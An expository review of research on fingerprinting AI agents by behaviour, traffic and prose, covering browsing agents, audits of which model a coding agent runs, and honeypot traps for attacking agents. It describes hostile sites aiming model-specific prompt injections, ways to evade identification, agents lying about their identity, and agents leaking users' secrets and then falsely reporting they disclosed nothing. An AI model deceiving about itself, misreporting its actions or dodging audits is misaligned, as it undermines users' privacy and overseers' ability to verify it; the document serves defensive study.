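Qwen3.5-27B transferred between the two Wikipedia sets far worse than the average suggests. Its F1 was above 90% on each set when the classifier had trained on that set, but below 2% when it had trained on the other. The sets used the same site, harness and instruction wording, and differed only in their questions. Different trivia questions seem unlikely to change a model's behaviour that much. One possible explanation is that the researchers' server ran the model at different speeds on the two occasions, in which case part of the fingerprint came from the server rather than the model.

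A separate experiment gives some evidence that a classifier can identify the model even when the serving program changes. The researchers ran three other open-weight models on two serving programs, then trained a classifier on sessions from one program and tested it on sessions from the other. Macro-F1 was 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.33 for guessing, and 0.70 to 0.73 without timing features. But the researchers did not vary the processor's type or location, either of which could change the timing.

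### When the visitor is a newcomer

All these scores are closed-set, meaning that every test session came from a model the classifier was trained on. To simulate an unknown model, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and checked whether the classifier could separate its sessions from those of the 13 enrolled models. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random session from the unknown model as less familiar than a random session from an enrolled one, so 0.5 is chance.

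Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on 2WikiMultiHop. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in the training data, scored 0.47 on 2WikiMultiHop, 0.38 on WebShop and 0.46 on DeepShop. On those three sets, the classifier tended to rate its sessions as slightly more familiar than sessions from models it had trained on.

The two results are compatible because the classifier learns only the boundaries between the models it is given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slowest enrolled model pauses for about 4 seconds between clicks and the next slowest for about 3. The trees will learn to assign anything slower than roughly 3.5 seconds to the slowest model, each with a slightly different cut-off. A session from an enrolled model with pauses of 3.6 seconds will split the trees' votes. A newcomer that pauses for 9 seconds is above every cut-off,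 so the trees all vote for the slowest model and the classifier mislabels the newcomer with high confidence. Once the newcomer is enrolled, a further cut-off at about 6 seconds separates it almost perfectly, even though the classifier's confidence gave no sign beforehand that it was unfamiliar.

A high closed-set score doesn't show that a site owner would notice a new model. She might mistake it for an older one and treat it accordingly, even though nobody tried to deceive her. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could respond to an unfamiliar session by collecting more traces and enrolling the new model. That would often work for a model like GPT-5.4, but one like Seed-2.0-Lite would seldom trigger the response. Each open-set score comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

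### Hiding the rhythm

The classifier relied mainly on timing until random pauses between actions disrupted it. The researchers chose the length of each pause uniformly at random between zero and a limit, and the original classifier did worse as they raised the limit. Retraining it on sessions with added pauses recovered most of the lost accuracy on all four task sets.

The trees have no single list of weights as logistic regression does, so the researchers tracked the change with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. On 2WikiMultiHop, click positions, link clicks and the share of structural keys such as Enter became more important, although some timing features remained useful.

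Some timing information survives random delays because the average delay is nearly the same in every long session. Suppose one model pauses for 2 seconds on average and another for 3, and each adds a random delay of up to 5 seconds. The averages become 4.5 and 5.5 seconds, which would badly mislead a classifier trained on the original pauses. But the added delay has a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds, so its average over 100 actions typically varies by only about 0.14 seconds. A classifier trained on delayed sessions can still use the one-second difference, unless the models' own pauses are very irregular.

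The second defence changed the agent's actions rather than their timing. With four open-weight models on WebShop, the researchers replaced the usual instruction with a fixed procedure: make one concise search, inspect the results in order, check the requirements on the product page, avoid going back, and stop after choosing. The original classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443, where guessing would give 0.25. After retraining on sessions that followed the procedure, it reached 0.955, slightly higher than its original score. Perhaps the procedure made each model more consistent across sessions, and this helped the classifier at least as much as the loss of differences between models hurt it. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of session scored 0.889 on the original prompts and 0.910 on the new ones.

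Both defences delay identification only until the site obtains labelled examples of the altered behaviour. A private procedure that changes often might delay it longer, but only as long as the model followed the procedure. The researchers did not test a harness that enforces uniform timing and clicks whatever the model does.

Both experiments also concern concealment rather than mimicry. To hide, an agent only needs the site to name the wrong model or none, whereas an impersonator has to make the site name a specific other model. The macro-F1 of 0.443 means the classifier was often wrong, but it isn't evidence that anyone could choose which wrong answer it gave. Delays are also of limited use for mimicry, because they can only make a model look slower.

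### Changing the harness

Changing the harness disrupted recognition more than changing the prompt did. For six of the models, Lugoloobi and colleagues collected a second set of sessions through Browser Use, an open-source harness that supplies the text of a page's code as well as screenshots. Training and testing on the same harness gave a macro-F1 of about 0.80 to 0.83. Training on one harness and testing on the other gave between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 0.17 for guessing. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

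The site therefore enrols a model together with its harness. The site's owner can enrol popular harnesses by running them herself, but she can't do this for one that someone wrote privately, so its user has some protection that customers of a well-known product lack.

A site can recognise a product from the traces its harness leaves, without knowing anything about the model. *FP-Agent* identifies products, each with its own harness. The researchers built a decoy website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and sent seven agents to it: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and 56 students completed 546 between them.

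A classifier that used 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse use had an F1 score above 0.999. One that used only technical attributes of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, scored about 0.80, mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical attributes when they ran on the same computer.

The behavioural features often result from a few lines of code. Skyvern enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent pastes text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac. None of the seven agents moves the mouse across the page as people do, because the pointer appears where the agent clicks. These quirks identify the products very reliably as shipped, but a rival could copy Skyvern's typing from its public source code without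 imitating its decisions. A user can also change the quirks by accident. Claude normally fills in a field without pressing keys, but it switched to keystrokes when the forum task's instructions told the agents to type.

The near-perfect score also depended on familiar tasks. When the researchers trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the behavioural F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight form. Adding the browser attributes raised all three scores above 0.93. Those higher scores may be optimistic, because the locally run agents shared a handful of test computers, while a product's customers use thousands of different ones. *FP-Agent* also cannot recognise a product as new if it is not one of the seven it was trained on.

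The researchers compared their classifier with the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus declares itself as a bot. The other six agents completed their tasks, although the classifier could detect all seven. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, since the classifier had been trained on those seven products on the same site. Still, it shows that self-identification is of little use to a site when agents can choose not to declare themselves.

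*Whose Agent Are You?* separates the effects of the harness and the model more cleanly. Three of its six agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The others were the browsing agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each with its maker's own model. A classifier identified all six agents, and human visitors, from behaviour alone without error. Something in the harness must have distinguished the three agents that shared a model.

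Network data did much worse. Identifying agents by how their browsers set up encrypted connections gave an F1 of 0.74 overall and zero for Google's agent, whose connections looked almost the same as those of the Anthropic and OpenAI agents.

The perfect score comes from 30 sessions per agent, all on one site with one prompt, so some of the differences between agents may be specific to that test. Four of the six agents skipped the last page on the list in every session, which the researchers attribute to those agents planning the whole visit in advance. The set of pages visited was one of the features, so the order of the pages on the list may have helped the classifier. The researchers argue that it would be hard for an agent to imitate human behaviour and network settings together, but they leave testing this to future work.

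### Recognition from encrypted traffic

An observer who owns no website can still recognise some agents from their network traffic. Encryption hides the content of messages between a user and an agent, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied 50 specialised agents, including tools for literature search, programming and drawing diagrams. These agents produce distinctive traffic because they work in stages. For example, an agent that draws pictures sends some text, pauses while it generates the image, then sends a large burst of data.

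AgentPrint divides a session into short intervals and counts the packets and bytes in each. A neural network then identifies the agent from these counts. It reached an F1 of 0.866 when all the agents were enrolled, and the median F1 per agent stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents it had not seen. The researchers wrote prompts that made each agent use its special abilities, because an e-mail assistant answering a casual health question produces much the same traffic as any chatbot. Ordinary use presumably includes many such sessions, which would make recognition harder.

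Traffic may also reveal the model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorised agents on their computers, cites a large benchmark in which classifiers recognised models from traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the separate models). It also notes that the observer needs a position on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that the result is only a probability that doesn't identify a particular program or user.

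### How recognition can harm the user

A site can use these methods to defend itself, for example against attacking agents that give false names. Lugoloobi and colleagues focus mainly on hostile sites that identify agents doing legitimate tasks. Some models are more susceptible than others to prompt injection, meaning text on a page that an agent mistakes for instructions. Once a site has identified the model, its operator can choose an injection known to work on it, instead of trying many and risking discovery. The operator can also show the injection only to that model, so an auditor who visits with a different one will see a harmless page.

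The site could also waste the user's money by serving an expensive model redundant text and confusing navigation that lengthen its reasoning, while other visitors get the normal page. It could also refuse service to one model or give it false information about a product. In each case the user bears the loss, although the site has identified only the model and may know nothing about the user.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that these harms could occur but don't measure them, so their F1 scores don't show how much more often a targeted attack would succeed. A hostile site may not need very accurate identification, since an injection aimed at the wrong model often just fails. Errors matter more for a site that blocks visitors by model, because they can turn away customers it meant to serve.

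Traffic analysis can expose the user more directly, by suggesting their occupation. Someone who regularly consults a diagnostic agent, for example, is more likely to be a doctor. Zhang and colleagues used the combination of agents a person uses to guess which of 12 occupational groups that person belongs to. The true group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all occupations. Among 49 real participants, the rate was 69.1%. Picking three groups at random would succeed about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

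A website can also learn about the user from the choices an agent makes. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one website and then complete a task on another. In one scenario, an agent learns from a membership list that its user belongs to a trade union. It then registers the user for a community event, where it can sign up through the union, another organisation, or none. The user has told it not to reveal personal details to any website, and signing up without an organisation works equally well. Agents that had read the affiliation still chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions.

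Agents holding a secret revealed it through their actions in 61.1% of sessions across 20 such scenarios and six models. They still revealed it in 56.7% of the sessions where they had written in their own notes that they must not share it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

A single choice can be ambiguous, because a model might favour the union option regardless of the user. Shahriar and colleagues therefore ran the agents without any secret to measure what each model picks by default. A website operator who could identify the model could make the same correction. If the operator knew that the model almost never picks the union option by default, they could infer the user's membership from one click with much more confidence.

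## Checking which model runs a coding or tool-using agent

A customer who pays for an agent can set it tasks, whereas a website owner can only watch what visiting agents happen to do. Suppose a software company subscribes to a coding agent advertised as running a particular model. The provider, or a reseller in between, could save money by running a cheaper model under the same name. The customer therefore needs to verify a claimed identity, which here is the advertised model.

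*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls fingerprinting active if the tester sends the model queries and reads its output, and passive if she sees only its output on queries she doesn't control. If she can see only the effects of the model's actions on its surroundings, the paper also calls it blind. Lugoloobi and colleagues identified browsing agents passively. An active tester can put every model in the same situation and choose situations in which models are known to behave differently.

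### Eight questions to a chat application

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model behind a chat application from its answers to eight questions. The paper presents this as a tool for security testers or attackers looking for an application's weaknesses, but a customer can use the same questions to check a provider's claim about which model it is running.

A good question gets very different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model however an application's developer has set it up. The researchers collected about 50 candidates and used a step-by-step search to find eight that worked well together. Some candidates ask the model about itself, and others mix several languages in one sentence. Others make a harmful request, because models word their refusals differently.

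Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Many models can't give it, and some give the name of another model whose output their developers used for training. A wrong answer can still help distinguish models. For example, Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered that it was Phi, which helps to tell the two apart.

LLMmap turns each of eight question-and-answer pairs into a vector, and a small neural network combines the vectors to name the model. It was trained on simulated applications, with each model run in 75 set-ups that varied the sampling settings, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and whether the application supplied retrieved documents. The test set-ups shared no prompts or settings with the training ones. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy, and three questions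 were enough for about 90%. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and most of the errors mistook it for a fine-tuned version of the same model.

An open-set variant stores one vector per model, so a tester can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. It identified models added this way 81% of the time. Another classifier, which decides whether a model is missing from the database, was right about 82% of the time.

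A provider who knows the questions can interfere with the test by changing the answers. When the researchers had the application replace every answer that contained a model's name or a stock refusal, accuracy fell by more than half. It recovered when the tester switched to other kinds of question.

In an agent, the harness adds its own instructions, tool descriptions and feedback to each question, and these can change the answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tested LLMmap inside coding harnesses, enrolling the models separately for each harness. It picked the right model out of 24 only 45% to 57% of the time. When the test included models that were not enrolled, LLMmap accepted 90% to 100% of them as enrolled ones. These results may somewhat understate LLMmap's accuracy because, at least in the first version of the study, its classifier learned from 20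 set-ups per model instead of 75.

### Three coding tasks, each in two versions

Wang and colleagues propose LIDAR, a method that compares how agents work rather than what they answer. The harness runs on the customer's computer and only the model is remote, so a dishonest provider can swap the model, give it extra instructions and rewrite its messages, but cannot alter the customer's record of which files the agent read, what it changed and which tests it ran.

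The customer gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in a normal version and a version with one change.

| Task | Normal version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| VERIFY: fix a function that mishandles strings of blank space | The prompt does not mention testing | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| RECOVER: run the tests, then fix a function that checks for even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run returns a temporary error |
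| RESOLVE: make a function trim user names, convert them to lower case and reject empty ones, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires capital letters to stay |

Both versions require the same final result, so a difference in the agent's behaviour between them is probably a response to the change. LIDAR keeps both records rather than just the difference, because an agent that always tests its work and one that never does would each show a difference of zero.

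The six runs together make one fingerprint sample. A small adapter for each harness translates that harness's log into common categories such as reading, editing, and successful or failed execution. LIDAR uses these categories to compute features such as whether the agent tested after its last edit, how often it repeated a step, and what it did after an error. It leaves out response times and anything the model writes about its identity. In one example, three models made equivalent one-line corrections but took 5, 8 and 14 steps.

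### Enrolling the models

The first version of the study, from September 2026, enrolled 36 models in two harnesses, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-swe-agent. For each model in each harness, the researchers used 36 runs to collect six fingerprint samples and another 36 for testing, making 5,184 runs in all. They stored separate references for each harness, so a customer who uses a different harness would have to enrol the models again.

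With only six samples per model, they chose a simple scoring method. They divided each of 958 features into a few possible values and estimated how often a model produces each value:

p = (N + ½) ÷ (n + K/2)

Here N is how many of the model's n samples had that value, and K is the number of possible values. As a made-up example, suppose one feature records whether the agent tests after its last edit when the prompt doesn't mention testing, and model X does so in six of six samples and model Y in one of six. The estimates are 6.5 ÷ 7 = 0.93 for X and 1.5 ÷ 7 = 0.21 for Y, so testing is about 4.3 times as likely under X. Without the added halves, the estimate for X not testing would be zero, and a single lapse would rule X out. LIDAR averages the logarithms of these estimates over all features that vary and picks the model with the highest average.

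This average counts related features several times, as the furniture seller did when she multiplied ratios that depended on the same harness. The study's November 2026 revision uses 272 features and a statistical model that allows for correlations between them. It has 15 enrolment samples for each of 24 models in each of three harnesses, the third of which is OpenHands.

In September, LIDAR identified the right model out of 36 in 88% of tests on OpenCode and 95% on mini-swe-agent. An older method that compares the text of repeated answers did almost as well on OpenCode, at 87%. In the November version, LIDAR's accuracy was between 91% and 99%, depending on the harness.

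### Flagging a substitute that nobody enrolled

If the provider is using a model that the customer has never enrolled, closed-set identification could wrongly match it to the model the provider claims to use. The November version therefore adds a detector that checks how well the sample matches the enrolled references and how far it lies from them. If the match is too poor, the verdict is "unknown". Otherwise the verdict supports or contradicts the provider's claim, depending on which model matches best.

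The researchers tested LIDAR on unenrolled models from the same families as the enrolled ones. It correctly accepted 71% to 76% of samples from enrolled models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unenrolled ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the correct-acceptance and correct-rejection rates, was about 80% in every harness.

At these rates, one failed audit is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 5 of 100 providers secretly run an unenrolled model and the other 95 are honest. About 4 of the 5 would fail to get a supporting verdict, but so would about 25 of the 95, so only about one failure in seven would come from a dishonest provider. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the audit and looking for sustained deviation. Repetition helps if the errors are random, but it helps less if LIDAR regularly misjudges a particular model.

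They also tried to disguise six closely related models from the GLM and Qwen families. Instructions to hide or change the model's identity left accuracy at 100% on OpenCode and reduced it from 97% to 92% on mini-swe-agent. Rewriting the model's messages to add a notice and remove model names did not change accuracy in either harness. The rewriting was an easy test for LIDAR because it left the agent's tool calls and edits unchanged.

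Wang and colleagues state that even when the verdict is supporting, matching behaviour doesn't establish that two models have the same weights, and doesn't authenticate the whole path between the customer and the model.

### One error, two repairs

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies a much narrower behaviour: how an agent reacts when it fails to copy a string correctly. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and different model families often divide the same text differently. The tester tells the agent to pass an awkward string to a tool unchanged. The tool accepts only valid JSON, a strict format for exchanging data, so even an invisible slip causes an error. The harness returns the error message to the model, which tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

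A search program looks for strings that the claimed model usually copies correctly, that the other candidates often get wrong, and that their tokenisers divide in different places. For two tokenisers, it measures the last property as

distance = 1 − (boundaries they share ÷ all boundaries that either one places)

If one tokeniser cuts a string after characters 3 and 6, and the other after characters 3, 5 and 7, they share one of the four distinct boundaries, so the distance is 0.75. When this distance was larger, models from different families tended to differ more in how often they failed, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.54.

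One of the test strings is "ID-892" with an invisible character (a zero-width non-joiner) after the hyphen. GPT-4o usually copies it into valid JSON. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which share a tokeniser, often add a line break after the invisible character. JSON doesn't allow a raw line break inside a string, so both Llama models get the same error.

The two models then repair the error differently. The 8B model often cuts the string short, which causes a second error because the value no longer meets the tool's rules, and the model gets stuck retrying. The 70B model more often replaces the raw line break with \n, JSON's code for a line break, and then completes the call.

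AgentTrace estimates how likely each model is to produce a given sequence. It multiplies the probability of the first outcome by the probability of each repair, given the repair before it. The invented figures below are for an agent that fails and then cuts the string short twice.

| Event | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The first call gives a JSON error | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The first repair cuts the string short | 0.7 | 0.15 |
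| The second repair cuts it again | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Whole sequence | 0.252 | 0.018 |

The sequence is 14 times as likely from the 8B model, although the first error didn't help distinguish the two models. AgentTrace divides the logarithm of each string's likelihood ratio by the number of repairs, so that one long loop of retries doesn't dominate the result, then adds these values over many strings.

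Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the claimed model, and two Llama, two Qwen and one Mistral model as possible substitutes. They told each substitute to claim to be GPT-4o and conceal its real identity. AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0% of the time with 50 strings, 92.8% with 10 and 65.2% with one. A classifier based on writing style was right 29.6% of the time.

Much of AgentTrace's accuracy came from the order of the repairs. With only the first outcome of each test, it was right 66.8% of the time overall, but within the Llama and Qwen pairs it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Counting the repairs but ignoring their order raised overall accuracy to 77.0%. With the full sequence, accuracy was 93% within the Llama pair and 97% within the Qwen pair.

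Zhao and colleagues also tried a system prompt that denied the model's identity and another that demanded JSON with no extra characters. Accuracy stayed above 94% with both. They report that it also stayed high when they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8, which makes a model's output more random.

These results come from a small, closed set of models released in 2024. Newer models may copy such strings more reliably, and if an agent makes no errors, there are no repairs to compare. In the main test, each of the 100 trials per model drew 50 strings from a reserve of exactly 50, so every trial used the same strings. The 96.0% figure therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would vary with different strings.

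### What a dishonest provider would have to copy

A substitute would have to reproduce many working habits at once to pass LIDAR. The September study grouped the features by the habit they measured. The most important group typically supplied less than 5% of the evidence for a correct identification, and more than 40 groups were needed to supply 80% of it. Copying one conspicuous habit, such as always testing after the last edit, would therefore achieve little.

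However, a system prompt could prescribe a whole way of working. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave browsing agents a fixed procedure, their original classifier's score fell by about half. Wang and colleagues told models to hide their names but not to work differently, so it is unknown how well LIDAR works against that kind of disguise.

A dishonest provider may need less imitation to fool AgentTrace, because AgentTrace uses strings that the claimed model usually copies correctly. The provider would mainly have to prevent errors, perhaps with a short program that corrects the JSON before the customer's harness receives it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software which standardises the output or strips invisible characters could partly suppress the signal, but the dishonest provider in their experiments changed only prompts and temperature. If the claimed model made characteristic errors,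 the provider would have to reproduce those errors and the repairs that follow.

Neither paper tested a model trained to imitate the claimed one, although Wang and colleagues cite research in which a provider trains a weaker model to pass an audit.

A provider that recognised a test could send it to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one, without having to imitate anything. Tests may be easy to recognise, because LIDAR's tasks are public and a string with an invisible character in the middle is unusual in ordinary work. Neither paper tested this strategy. The customer could make it harder by examining passively recorded sessions of her own ordinary work, which give the provider no test to recognise. But she would lose the controlled comparison, which could make the check less accurate, since the browsing study's classifier did much worse on kinds of task it had not trained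 on.

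## Identifying attacking agents that lie about what they are

A defender under cyberattack can't give the attacking agent test tasks, as LIDAR and AgentTrace require, because the attacker writes the agent's instructions. She sees only the requests that reach her machines and any commands the agent runs on them. *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, works within these limits by using the one thing the defender still controls, which is what the agent finds on her machines.

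She can set up a honeypot, a decoy system built to be attacked, and put credentials that look valuable behind a form. To get them, an agent has to fill in the form, and its answers become part of her trace. The paper calls such a service a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which a person's pronunciation of one word revealed where he came from.

The traps identify an agent's model and harness, but not the person who sent it. Defenders could still follow that combination across many attacks and test their defences against the software that attackers really use.

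### Which requests separate models

One trap imitates a server that hands out keys for updating the software of electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. To open a session, the agent must state which model it runs on. It must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note before the server releases the keys.

Some requests are more informative than others. Pasquini and colleagues measure this by a request's discriminative power, δ. If c and c′ are two configurations (each a model with its harness), and g(c) and g(c′) are the probability distributions of what they submit in response to request g, then

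δ(g) = the average of TV(g(c), g(c′)) over all pairs of different configurations

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two configurations' probabilities for each possible submission. It is 0 if the two configurations submit the same things equally often and 1 if they have no submissions in common.

Here is an invented example with two models in the same harness and two requests.

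| Request | Submission | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User name for a login | admin | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| | root | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| First words of a log entry | "Window opened" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| | "Planned change" | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| | "Keys issued" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With only one pair of configurations, δ is the distance between them, which is 0.1 for the user name and 0.7 for the log entry. If the defender starts out thinking the two models are equally likely and picks the better match after one submission, she will be right with probability (1 + δ) ÷ 2. That is 55% for the user name, barely better than tossing a coin, and 85% for the log entry.

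With more than two configurations, the average can be high even when the request doesn't separate one of the pairs at all. If two of three models write identically and the third never overlaps with them, δ is still 0.67.

Nobody can calculate δ for free text, because the number of possible submissions is practically unlimited. Pasquini and colleagues therefore have agents improve the traps by trial and error. Claude Opus 5 designs a trap, and five models attack it three times each. A second agent then tries to sort the attack records by source without seeing the answers, and a third revises the trap. The researchers also ask the attacking agents afterwards whether they suspected a decoy. The five models are among the 15 used in the final tests, so the traps may work better on those models than on new ones.

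### Finding the true name among the false ones

Attacking agents often give false names even when nobody has told them to. Across three traps that required a model name, 32% of runs included at least one false name, and only 49% of all declarations named the model actually running. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point gave their name as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 gave it as GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data, or that some developers trained their models on the output of those older models.

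The lies are repetitive, which makes them easy to filter. The traps reject badly formed names, placeholders such as "test-model" and any name on a blacklist of retired models, then repeat what the field requires. They never show an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it. The analysis uses the first valid declaration, meaning one that has the right format, names a language model and isn't on the blacklist.

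In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six retired models from three developers before naming itself, and it later claimed to be yet another model. The rule takes the first valid name, so it correctly picks the seventh. Over all runs, the first name an agent gave was right 76% of the time, and the first valid name was right 89%.

A form field also revealed the model's true name much more often than prompt injection did. When Pasquini and colleagues tested both methods on five models, the form succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, while a published injection that asked for the same information failed in all 30. The agents recognised the injection as an attack on themselves, and many concluded that the server was a trap. None of them treated the form's model field as hostile during the attack.

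### Recognising a model by its prose

If an agent gives no valid name, the defender still has the text the agent wrote. For example, Kimi K3 opened one session under the name of a retired Gemini model, then wrote a log entry to get the keys. That entry was the only useful evidence of which model had written it.

The text classifier breaks each piece of writing into character n-grams, which are runs of two to five characters within a word. "Log" contains "lo", "og" and "log". It counts them and gives less weight to those that appear in nearly every text, which turns each piece of writing into a long vector. The average of an agent's vectors is its fingerprint, f. To enrol a model, the defender runs a few simulated attacks with it and stores the average of their fingerprints as the model's template, T. The classifier then picks the model m with the highest value of

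cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

Here μ is the average of the enrolled fingerprints, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Every log entry for this server is about keys, substations and rollbacks, so all the templates would look alike without subtracting μ. Suppose, using made-up vectors of two numbers, that f − μ is (3, 1) and that two templates, after the same subtraction, are (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Their similarities to f − μ are 0.99 and −0.14, so the classifier picks the first model.

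This simple method did at least as well as the more elaborate ones that Pasquini and colleagues tried, including sentence embeddings, and it worked better on new models. They call it open-set because it lets the defender add a new model without retraining, as the open-set variant of LLMmap does. However, it always picks the nearest template and never returns "unknown".

### Results for fifteen models

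The attacking agents ran in three popular harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. Each run had one of seven goals, such as collecting passwords or leaving a way back in. Two of the three traps, the MCP server and a change-approval desk that uses A2A (a protocol for messages between agents), required both a name and written text. The third, a machine that accepts remote logins over SSH, required only a name. The combined reading uses the declared name if there is a valid one and the text classifier otherwise.

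| Trap | Declared name | Text alone | Text alone, new task | Text alone, new harness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 36% | 41% | 91% |
| A2A desk | 90% | 54% | 54% | 51% | 92% |
| SSH machine | 84% | none collected | none collected | none collected | 84% |

Text alone identified the right model about half the time, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 models. Accuracy ranged from 21% for GLM-5.3 to 81% for Grok 4.6. Text raised the combined score by only two or three points because the rule uses it only when the agent has given no valid name. The combined score stayed at 90% to 92% when the researchers left a whole task or harness out of the classifier's training data, mainly because a declared name doesn't depend on training.

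Ediga and Chattopadhyay's Trace, as Pasquini and colleagues describe it, identifies the family of the model behind an attacking agent from the shell commands the agent types on a honeypot. It named the right family in 98% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 54%, because Trace had to choose among only seven models, all of them enrolled, in one scenario with no variation in the task. Trace's pool also had only one model per family, whereas the panel of 15 includes close relatives, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Its result therefore can't show whether the commands identify a family or just the one member that the researchers enrolled.

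### Recognising the harness from its side effects

A harness affects an agent's prose much less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues built a fourth trap that tests what the harness does automatically. The trap imitates a system for updating a fleet of computers, and its log appears to leak three credentials: a password inside a web address, a signed token in two parts and a signed token in three parts.

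Some harnesses hide secrets before the model sees them, each by its own rules. Hermes Agent shortens both tokens but leaves the password unchanged. OpenClaw shortens the password and the three-part token. OpenCode and Claude Code change nothing. If the agent tries to log in with a password that has dots in the middle, the harness is probably OpenClaw. If it uses the complete three-part token, the harness is neither OpenClaw nor Hermes Agent.

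The trap also waits 150 seconds before it answers one request. Some harnesses cut the connection after a fixed time, while others leave the command running and let the model work on something else. It also tests whether several checks that the model orders in one step arrive at once or one after another.

Together these tests identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. In just under half of the runs, only the harness could have caused the evidence, and those identifications were all correct. In most of the others, the model could have produced the same evidence itself, for example by setting its own time limit, and three of these runs gave a wrong answer. The other three failures came from sessions of only four to six requests. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of its distinctive behaviour may come from the model.

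Telling the model to lie doesn't change how its harness masks a password. An attacker would have to change the harness's settings or code, which the study did not test. Such a change would not be very difficult. Pasquini and colleagues learned the default behaviour of about twenty harnesses by reading their source code, and an imitator could do the same.

### Agents with instructions to give a false name

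The researchers tested deliberate lying on the A2A desk with six models, running Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and the other five in Hermes Agent. Each agent's goal was to gain initial access. An extra passage in the system prompt told the agent never to reveal its model, version or maker, and to give a particular false name whenever asked. The false name was that of one of three real models, none of them among the 15 that the researchers had enrolled. For comparison, the same six models also attacked without this instruction.

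The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%.

| Reading | No instruction to lie | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Text alone | 81% | 77% |
| Combined, declared name first | 100% | 8% |
| Combined, with the proposed repair | 100% | 79% |

Hiding the name barely affected the prose, and the text classifier still recognised most of the models. Combining the classifier with the declared name nevertheless failed as badly as using the declared name alone. The false names were valid, so the rule accepted them and never checked the text, which would have contradicted them. A better text classifier would not have helped. If a rule checks behaviour only when a claim is missing, anyone who can write a plausible claim can avoid the behaviour check.

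The rule did well in the main test because false names there were accidental and mostly on the blacklist. How well it works elsewhere depends on how many attackers lie on purpose. By the figures in the table, relying on the declared name alone beats relying on the text alone only if fewer than about 17% of visiting agents have instructions to lie. If text were right only 54% of the time, as in the main test on this trap, and honest declarations 90% of the time, the threshold would be about 44%. But defenders can't assume the share of lying agents will stay fixed, because an attacker who has heard of the traps can add the instruction in a few sentences.

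Text accuracy in the lying experiment was probably higher than a defender should expect, because the experiment used a single goal and the templates already included every task and harness in it. The six models were not especially easy to recognise, since text alone identified them in only about 53% of runs on average in the main test. The small fall from 81% to 77% is more informative than either figure, because both conditions had the same advantages.

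The proposed repair is to accept a declared name only if that model has an enrolled template, and otherwise to identify the agent from its text. Pasquini and colleagues report that this raises accuracy on lying agents from 8% to 79% without lowering it for other agents. It works because all three false names belonged to models without templates. The repair does not protect against an agent that claims to be an enrolled model. If an attacker ran MiniMax-M3 and told it to claim to be Grok 4.6, the repaired rule would accept the claim and again ignore the text.

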